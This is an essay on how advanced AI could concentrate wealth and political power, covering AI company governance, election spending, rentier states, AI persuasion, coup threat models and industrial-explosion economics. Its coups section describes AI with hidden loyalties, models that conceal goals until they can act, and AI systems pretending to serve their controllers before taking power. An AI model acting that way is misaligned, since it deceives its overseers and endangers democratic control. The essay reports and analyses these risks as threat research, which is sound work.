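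But chips lose value much faster than railway lines. If they lost 30% a year, they would be worth about a third of their original price after three years, so a buyer would have to use them quickly. A crash could even help new companies by making computing cheap. Open-weight models would also survive a crash, and Princeton CITP suggests that they could support later innovation. For the surviving firms, customers, staff and electricity connections would probably be more durable gains than chips.

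It isn't obvious which developers would fail. Ortutay describes Anthropic as unprofitable under standard accounting rules and likely to run through its cash quickly without new funding. Mowshowitz considers it profitable because most of its reported loss involved no cash leaving the company. That part of the loss arose because a rise in Anthropic's share price increased the value of notes it had promised to convert into shares. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale and, by Ortutay's figures, only $6.2 billion of debt. The $900 billion it has promised to spend is a greater danger, because that is more than 13 years' revenue at the third-quarter rate and Anthropic can afford it only if it keeps growing.

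### Who controls the companies?

A company's shareholders don't necessarily control it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. Some carry a claim on profits, some carry votes, and only Class A carries both in the ordinary way.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of most shareholder votes | Yes |
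| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of most shareholder votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own only around 9% of the company, but their single Class F share gives them a voting majority on most questions. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which they can do without losing that majority. The majority ends if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Anthropic warns the public that Class A shareholders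 "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The trust is supposed to stop Anthropic's founders from putting profit or their own interests ahead of the company's mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees choose most of the directors, so they could in principle install a board that would dismiss the chief executive. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

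A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company and appoints its board, while Microsoft owns 27% but does not appoint the board. So OpenAI's controlling body, unlike Anthropic's trustees, has a large financial interest in the company's success. The foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held.

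Legal control can also fail when somebody tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

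The employees won because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. They used their power to protect a chief executive, but they could equally have used it to stop one. If AI took over most of a developer's research and engineering, a threat to walk out would be much less effective, and whoever held the votes would have fewer people to persuade.

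## How could AI wealth become political power?

OpenAI's employees could overrule their board in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. Governments also depend on workers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens a similar but weaker power over them. If AI replaced these people, a small group might come to control a country without staging a coup or cancelling an election.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a hypothetical country where AI wealth has become political power in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Parties rely on AI systems to pick their candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of the technology companies that built the systems. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide what the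 country invests in. They can strike deals with other powerful people and turn the public against their opponents, so they don't need robot armies.

Hadshar expects only moderate concentration of power if AI stops improving at today's level. Extreme concentration depends on AI doing most or all human work, because money could then buy labour almost without limit. Copying an AI system takes only chips and electricity, while a billionaire who wants a hundred thousand employees today has to find and train them and persuade them to cooperate, and some will refuse.

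### Money in elections

Americans and American companies can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that campaign independently of the candidates. In the 2026 midterms, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The industry was divided over regulation. The largest network, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a non-profit related to Public First (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections, but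 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Neither network got much for its money in the races that attracted the most attention. The table combines figures from Stan with figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
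|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

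Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to keep him out of Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's most expensive fight didn't produce a friendlier legislator.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI donors had already begun to pull back. Sledge found in late October that contested general-election races had received only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) argues that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt the candidates they supported.

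This is good evidence that AI companies can't yet buy an election on an issue voters care about. It is weaker evidence that their money has no influence, because most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats did well, and they might have lost by more without that money.

Political money can also influence legislators through fear. Suppose 100 legislators each believe that voting to regulate AI carries a 2% risk of a $10 million campaign against them. A super PAC could make all 100 nervous by running only two such campaigns, for a total of $20 million.

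The cryptocurrency industry used super PACs this way before AI companies did. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. The industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that defeats like this weaken the PACs' influence over Congress, which rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake still advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

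AI companies could afford to spend far more on politics. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $79 million of revenue about every ten hours. Legum (2026) found in *$1.4 billion in dark money* that Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI, spent $436 million on the midterms, more than the ten largest donors of 2018 combined. Another $1.4 billion came from non-profits that don't disclose their donors, so outsiders don't know how much of it came from AI fortunes. Zdun and Schleifer (2026) report in *Midterms* that the 20 largest donors to federal races contributed about $2 billion, and that many of these donors come from technology.

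In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars, much larger than Musk's. For comparison, he notes that John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of the US economy, which would be around $600 billion today. Corporations put a record $737 million into the 2026 midterms, according to Public Citizen's *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026). A $1 trillion fortune returning 5% a year would earn that much in under six days. Amodei's own company could help create the danger he describes, and he would be among the beneficiaries.

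Some rich people take office themselves instead of donating to politicians. Oxfam's *Resisting the Rule of the Rich* (2026) estimates that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office. The estimate shows that great wealth and office often go together, but not how often the wealth came first, since some politicians became rich because they held power.

Lobbying attracts less attention than elections do, and the tobacco industry used it for decades to delay regulation that would have benefited most people. AI companies have an extra advantage because they know more about their products than regulators do. A legislator who wants to limit the capabilities of an unreleased model may have to ask its developer what they are.

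### Governments that need a few companies

A government may yield to a company it depends on, even if the company has never made a political donation. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, and that money came from many companies. Suppose wages collapsed and three AI companies paid half of a country's taxes in roughly equal shares. If one of them threatened to move its data centres abroad, the government would risk losing about a sixth of its tax revenue.

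Defence and public services could create a similar dependence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect governments to automate because their rivals will, and because AI systems work around the clock and don't build power bases of their own. Politicians might then ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. They would still formally make the decisions, but a government that had dismissed its own experts would struggle to check the advice and would find it even harder to change supplier.

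Governments have disciplined powerful companies before. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest until then, days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. In 1911, the US Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Companies need land, electricity and courts that enforce their contracts, and a government can withhold all of these.

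These cases are strong evidence against the idea that AI companies would simply outgrow the state. But they also suggest that wealth and power could stay concentrated after the state intervened. The Chinese government took power away from a billionaire and kept it for itself. The Standard Oil ruling reduced one company's control over a market, but Rockefeller kept his shares in the companies that replaced it and became even richer.

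Neither government relied on the company for its army, either. A state that shut down its only supplier of military AI would disarm itself, so its ability to discipline AI companies depends partly on having several suppliers.

### When nobody needs the workers

A strike works because stopping work costs the employer money. If dockworkers can shut a port that earns $10 million a day, a 20-day strike costs the owner $200 million, so it makes sense for the owner to accept almost any demand that would cost less. If automated cranes can keep 80% of the port running, the same strike costs $40 million. The union loses four-fifths of its leverage even if the owner never lays anyone off.

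Skilled workers can also refuse to do particular jobs. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies in harmful industries may now struggle to recruit, but could easily use competent AI workers instead. Consumers would lose leverage too. Their spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, but a boycott by people with little income wouldn't worry many companies.

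Organised labour has already lost ground in American politics for reasons unrelated to AI. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) finds that labour has disappeared from the 40 largest midterm donors since 2010, when the Supreme Court lifted limits on independent political spending, while new industries such as crypto have surged.

Some scholars think the loss of this leverage could undermine democracy. They draw on *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a ruling elite that faces a revolt and can use force, offer money or extend the vote. Money may not satisfy the protesters, because the elite can stop paying once they go home. The vote is a more credible promise because it lets ordinary people set taxes in later years too.

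An elite facing a revolt will concede the vote only if using force would cost it more than democracy. Suppose that putting down the revolt would destroy 20% of the elite's wealth, while democracy would take 15% in taxes. The elite would then concede the vote. But if automated police and soldiers cut the cost of force to 5%, it would use force instead.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, suggests in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that automation could remove the economic and military conditions that favoured democracies, making them as rare as they were before industrialisation. Amodei similarly argues that democracy depends on the population as a whole being necessary to the economy.

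Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to societies that keep all their democratic institutions. They distinguish explicit influence on a government, such as voting, from the influence people have because the government relies on them. States built schools partly because they needed educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. Officials and police officers can also refuse an order or carry it out slowly. This second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a state without it.

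On this view, people could lose influence while becoming richer. Elections would continue, but the government would find it easier to roll back civil liberties because it would no longer need the people who objected. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry or company replaces people with AI for its own reasons and the effects add up.

Acemoglu and Robinson's own theory gives a good reason to doubt that people would lose political power if their work lost its economic value. In the theory, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat that produced it, so people who already have it may not need to remain economically useful to keep their influence. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their case doesn't show what would happen if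 nobody had any work to withhold.

Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who describe a gradual loss of human influence, assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while that loss happens. People who are losing their jobs can still vote during the transition and could use their votes to slow it down. The results of the data-centre ballots make uninterrupted progress look like a less safe assumption than it did in early 2025.

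In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines how AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He considers this a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would have severe consequences, and thinks AI could also create a world of abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### What oil states suggest

In some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, the government already gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing people's work. Saudi Arabia's government, for example, has drawn about 75% of its revenue from oil. Such a government gains little from building schools, because it doesn't need educated taxpayers. And people who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money.

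Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries with diverse economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Some writers on AI warn that governments and companies that earn their money from AI instead of from people's work could suffer a similar "intelligence curse".

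The evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to promote dictatorship. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger depends on who collects the money as well as how much there is.

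Dictators with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Each also received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

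Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. A ruler who fears a revolt has reason to fund clinics and schools even if the economy doesn't need the people who use them. This supports Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people's ability to disrupt can replace their ability to produce.

But Omanis received services without gaining the right to choose their government. The threat of unrest also has to stay credible, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to weaken it by helping states predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. A state with oil money still needs people to watch the cameras and drive the tanks.

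Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It has saved its oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. But it already had a stable democracy, honest courts and a capable civil service before it found oil. Its example is encouraging for countries that have these institutions when advanced AI arrives, but less so for the rest. Even for strong democracies, Norway is an incomplete test, because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue.

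AI also differs from oil in ways that could help or hurt. A government can always tax an oil field because it stays where it is, but an AI company can shift some of its computing abroad. On the other hand, competition may leave an AI developer with little excess profit, whereas an oil producer can profit from the same field for decades.

Voters in a working democracy would also have a stronger motive to tax AI income as their wages fell. Suppose the government taxes all income at rate *t* and shares the proceeds equally. If the average income is *m* and a voter's own income is *y*, the voter gains *t*(*m* − *y*). With a tax of 30%, an average income of $100,000 and a typical voter on $80,000, that voter gains $6,000. If automation cuts the voter's income to $20,000 while the average stays the same, the gain is $24,000. (This ignores any effect of the tax on investment.)

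The power to tax is therefore a serious reply to the comparison with oil states, as long as votes determine policy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution could weaken voters' control over policy. Governments now depend on their citizens for money. If most people lived on payments from the state, that dependence would be reversed, and a government could threaten to withhold the payments from people who opposed its policies. The threat would be greater if officials could stop the payments easily.

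### What people read and believe

Almost nobody wants extreme power concentration, but Hadshar's main worry is that people won't understand what is happening well enough to stop it. Events may move too fast to follow, or powerful people may deliberately create confusion.

Owners of newspapers and television channels have always been able to influence politics, but they print or broadcast the same thing to everyone. An AI assistant answers each person separately, and people may ask it about matters they would never look up in a newspaper. Suppose half of all voters consult the same assistant before an election, and its answers move one in fifty of them from one candidate to the other. That changes 1% of all votes and shifts the margin by two percentage points, which would be enough to change the result only in a close race.

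Experiments suggest that such effects are possible. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its answers with information, could make it considerably more persuasive, but these methods also tended to make it less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study. In ordinary life, people can close a chat that lectures them, and they also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns.

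Competition also offers some protection against slanted answers, because users can compare assistants, and researchers can put the same questions to every model and publish the differences. Such comparisons become harder when assistants tailor their answers to what they know about each user, because outsiders don't see the answers each user gets.

The 2026 midterms are a reason for optimism, since AI companies failed to make themselves popular even though so many people use their products. But there is no sign that the companies tried to win popularity through their chatbots' answers. Voters could also see what they were opposing, because data centres are large buildings in people's towns. They would find it much harder to notice that an assistant's summary had left out the best argument for a tax on AI companies.

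## Could a small group take control of a state or the world?

Donations, lobbying and slanted answers all work through elections and laws. In a coup, a small group instead seizes the state illegally, usually by getting part of the army to obey and the rest to stay out of the way. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but that is still a lot of people, and they have to follow orders that many of them know are illegal.

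Soldiers don't always cooperate with an attempt to seize power. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours of declaring it.

Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each person involved has a 1% chance of giving the plan away, a plot of 20 people stays secret about 82% of the time, and a plot of 500 less than 1% of the time. Even after a successful coup, the new ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers to keep doing their jobs.

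Advanced AI could let a small group seize power without needing many human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, cyber offence and weapons development. It identifies three dangers: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

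### How AI could make coups easier

Rulers have to earn their soldiers' loyalty and keep it, but a developer could train military AI to obey one person. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since military systems will attract a lot of scrutiny, but it could happen through haste. For example, an army facing a dangerous rival might buy robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders.

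Soldiers decide individually whether to obey an order, but robots running the same model will probably all obey or all refuse. A model that reliably refused illegal orders could therefore protect a country better than its soldiers' consciences do, while a badly trained one would remove that protection everywhere at once.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to deal with, because an AI system could appear to follow the law while secretly serving one person. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially once AI has replaced the engineers who might notice. Systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems they help to build, including some that armies later use. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Inspectors would be less likely to catch a hidden loyalty if the developer's technology were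 far ahead of theirs.

A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for itself. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A few executives or officials with exclusive access would have more expert help than any government has now. They could use it to plan a seizure of power even if the army had not yet replaced any soldiers with AI.

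A small group could use AI to seize power even if the AI were not trustworthy. Its members might stage a coup with AI systems that were only pretending to serve them, and later lose power to those systems.

### Safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and let several independent groups test whether it does. It also says developers should audit their models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and secure them well enough that even their own executives can't tamper with them. To prevent exclusive access to the strongest systems, developers should give several independent parties access, and disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power.

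Governments could write these requirements into contracts and laws, and both the executive and the legislature would need technical staff to check compliance. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging frontier AI development into one central project, unless other dangers make that necessary.

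Using several AI suppliers looks like one of the more reliable safeguards, because it can still work even if inspectors miss a hidden loyalty in one company's systems. It helps much less if every supplier builds its systems to obey the same president.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But no leader could remove all of them alone, and some leaders might never consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity came up. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree on safeguards early, while each still has to worry that someone else will take over.

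### From one country to the world

In their summary of the report, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best first step toward ruling the world might be a coup in the country that leads in AI.

That country might be able to dominate the world without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether it could do so through economic growth alone. Countries that all grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, a country with a small head start pulls further ahead, even if its rivals later follow the same path.

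For example, suppose the leader's output in *t* years will be 10/(10 − *t*) times its level today, and a rival follows the same path one year behind, at 10/(11 − *t*). The leader's growth rate starts at 10% a year, reaches 20% after five years and 100% after nine.

| Years from now | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 55% |
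| 9 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 92% |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% |

If both economies had kept growing at 10% a year, the leader's share would have stayed at 52%.

The formula gives infinite output after ten years, so growth must eventually slow, and the leader's advantage depends heavily on when it does. If each economy stopped growing when it reached ten times the leader's present output, the leader's share would peak at two-thirds and the rival would draw level a year later. If each stopped at a thousand times, the rival would still draw level eventually, but the leader would first have more than 90% of the output for about a year. The leader could do a lot in that year to prevent the rival from ever catching up.

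Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. No country now earns more than a quarter of world income, according to 80,000 Hours. A country with a quarter would have to increase its output about 300-fold relative to everyone else's to reach 99%.

The analysis leaves out that other countries might use force to stop the leader, a large omission because several of them have nuclear weapons. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and the planned Golden Dome defence system would include interceptors in orbit. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United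 States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

### Companies, presidents and autocrats

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates that a group of fewer than 25 people has about a 23% chance of gaining control of humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, meaning that AI dependably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both would happen would put the risk from this scenario at about 12%.

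The 23% estimate is mostly judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the resulting ranges are wide. Small changes in such inputs can change the result a lot. If a takeover requires four steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the overall chance is 6%. At 60% each it is 13%, and at 70% it is 24%. So the figure is useful mainly as one person's considered view that the risk is neither tiny nor the most likely outcome.

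The comparison between routes may be more informative. Routes led only by AI company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total, while more than half of the total involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company.

Company leaders would need an enormous technological lead to seize power on their own. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a vast difference in capability. The police and the army might then have to rely on one company's AI to defend the country against that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, AI systems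 throughout the government would secretly serve that person instead of the state.

Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to verify both. The sales rule would directly reduce exclusive access, but it would also give more people powerful models sooner.

The main obstacle to a company taking over is its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch argues that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company takeover. Nationalisation would stop the company's executives from taking power, but it could let the head of government decide whose instructions the most advanced AI obeys.

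A head of government already commands the army and can pressure companies, so they would need less of a technological lead to seize power. In a democracy, judges, legislators, officials and military officers can obstruct this by refusing to cooperate, but only while the leader still needs them. Before AI replaces many people in the military and government, it is therefore important to settle whom it must obey.

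An autocrat has already overcome most of that domestic resistance and doesn't need a coup. Overtaking the democracies is harder, in large part because advanced chips are difficult to get. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. American export restrictions therefore make it harder for China to catch up. This obstacle would shrink if Chinese factories learned to make comparable chips, or if a war cut everyone off from Taiwan's chips.

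### A survey of 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. This helps remove misunderstandings and reduces the pressure to agree with eminent colleagues, but the answers are still opinions.

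Experts rated the severity of the risks they knew most about, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Power centralisation averaged 3.47, just behind three other risks at 3.49. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 18% (confidence interval 12% to 25%) if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 11% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

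The 18% and the 23% refer to very different events. The experts were rating a category that includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something as serious as a global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output, so AI could cause a "catastrophe" in this sense without anybody seizing power. The survey is good evidence that many experts take the concentration of power seriously, but it provides little evidence about coups.

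For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to governance bodies, including governments, and to the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition gives developers a reason not to act on that responsibility. Coups pose a further difficulty, because heads of government and leaders of AI companies are among the people most likely to attempt one.

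### Reasons for doubt

Anyone who tried to take over would face rivals with AI of their own. Several companies are close to the frontier, and other countries have armies and intelligence services that would notice an attempt and might try to stop it. Ordinary people could also become harder to control. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. He also describes the opposite scenario, closer to the surveillance state in Orwell's *1984*. Better-informed citizens would help against a leader who gains power gradually, but much less against one who already controls an automated army.

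Institutions might also adopt AI slowly. Armies keep equipment for decades, and officers have good reasons not to trust their lives to a system that might fail or act against them. Slow adoption would give courts and legislators time to make rules. However, competition with other countries could speed it up, and if a few automated battalions were enough for a coup, the danger of one would begin long before AI had replaced most soldiers. Slow adoption by armies also wouldn't stop an AI company from using its best systems internally.

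Physical limits are a stronger objection to world domination than to a coup. A company can copy software in minutes, but not mines, power stations or factories. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, doubling it every two to three years. He judged this plausible by 2100 but far from certain, in part because such growth has no precedent and a few tasks that machines couldn't do might hold back everything else. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls his report and a later one useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods.

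If growth never accelerated that much, one country would find it very hard to outgrow all the others. But a coup within a country requires only enough control over its existing army, not rapid growth.

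## Could self-reproducing machines run an economy without workers?

One country could outgrow the rest of the world only if its machines could build more machines without relying on human workers. A developer can copy software in minutes, but making more chips to run it is much harder. A chip factory needs machine tools, purified silicon and a power station, and those need mines, ships and roads. People still work at every step.

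In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe self-reproducing capital as a network of factories that together can make everything in the network. One factory might make motors and another the machines that wind them, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself.

### When capital alone makes more capital

Trammell and Korinek's simplest formula for an automated economy is Y = AK + BL. Y is yearly output, K is the value of all capital, and A is how much a dollar of capital produces in a year. BL is the small part of output that workers still produce. Without workers, the formula becomes Y = AK, and all the income goes to the owners of capital.

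Suppose owners reinvest a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction δ (delta) of the capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by *s*AK − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = *s*A − δ

Output grows at the same rate, g, so it doubles every 0.69/g years. Unlike in today's economy, A stays constant as capital accumulates, because the economy can build its own workers.

Davidson and Hadshar use figures for US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. That makes A about 0.5. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the formula gives these results:

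| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 25% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 20% | 0% | Never |

The last row is close to what people do now. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce, since extra factories are useless without extra workers to staff them. Explosive growth would therefore need both machines that can do the work and owners who save far more. Binder expects owners to save more because companies and countries that didn't reinvest would fall behind those that did.

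### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion. They present their estimates as a rough research note.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following advice from AI | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Robots double in about a year at first |
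| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that can build almost anything | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold increase comes from multiplying three guesses. AI coaching could make average workers twice as productive, better management could triple the output of the average firm, and people who lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. This seems too high as a forecast of output because it counts only labour, and bricklayers who work ten times as fast also need ten times as many bricks.

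Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best people do, could replace six such workers and earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this estimate because new robot factories would also have to be built, and a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one or two. They settle on roughly a year, although their appendix concludes that it would take "a few years". By their count, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

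Growth would then accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost halves. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow, so some physical limit would have to slow the growth.

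They think energy would set that limit. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. That share is very generous, because solar panels that convert a fifth of the light would have to cover a quarter of the planet's surface, nearly as much as all its land. But cutting the limit to a thousandth would remove only ten of the 30 doublings between today's number of humanoid robots and 100 trillion. The shakier assumption is that the costs of robots and everything else a factory needs would keep falling through so many doublings.

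The evidence for the last stage comes from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but self-reproducing machines, unlike animals, would also have to build infrastructure such as power stations.

### Energy, materials and construction time

Binder tests the robot-factory stage with US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the steel bought by machine makers. He combines the tables with data on each industry's equipment to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. This calculation extends the AK formula from one kind of capital to hundreds.

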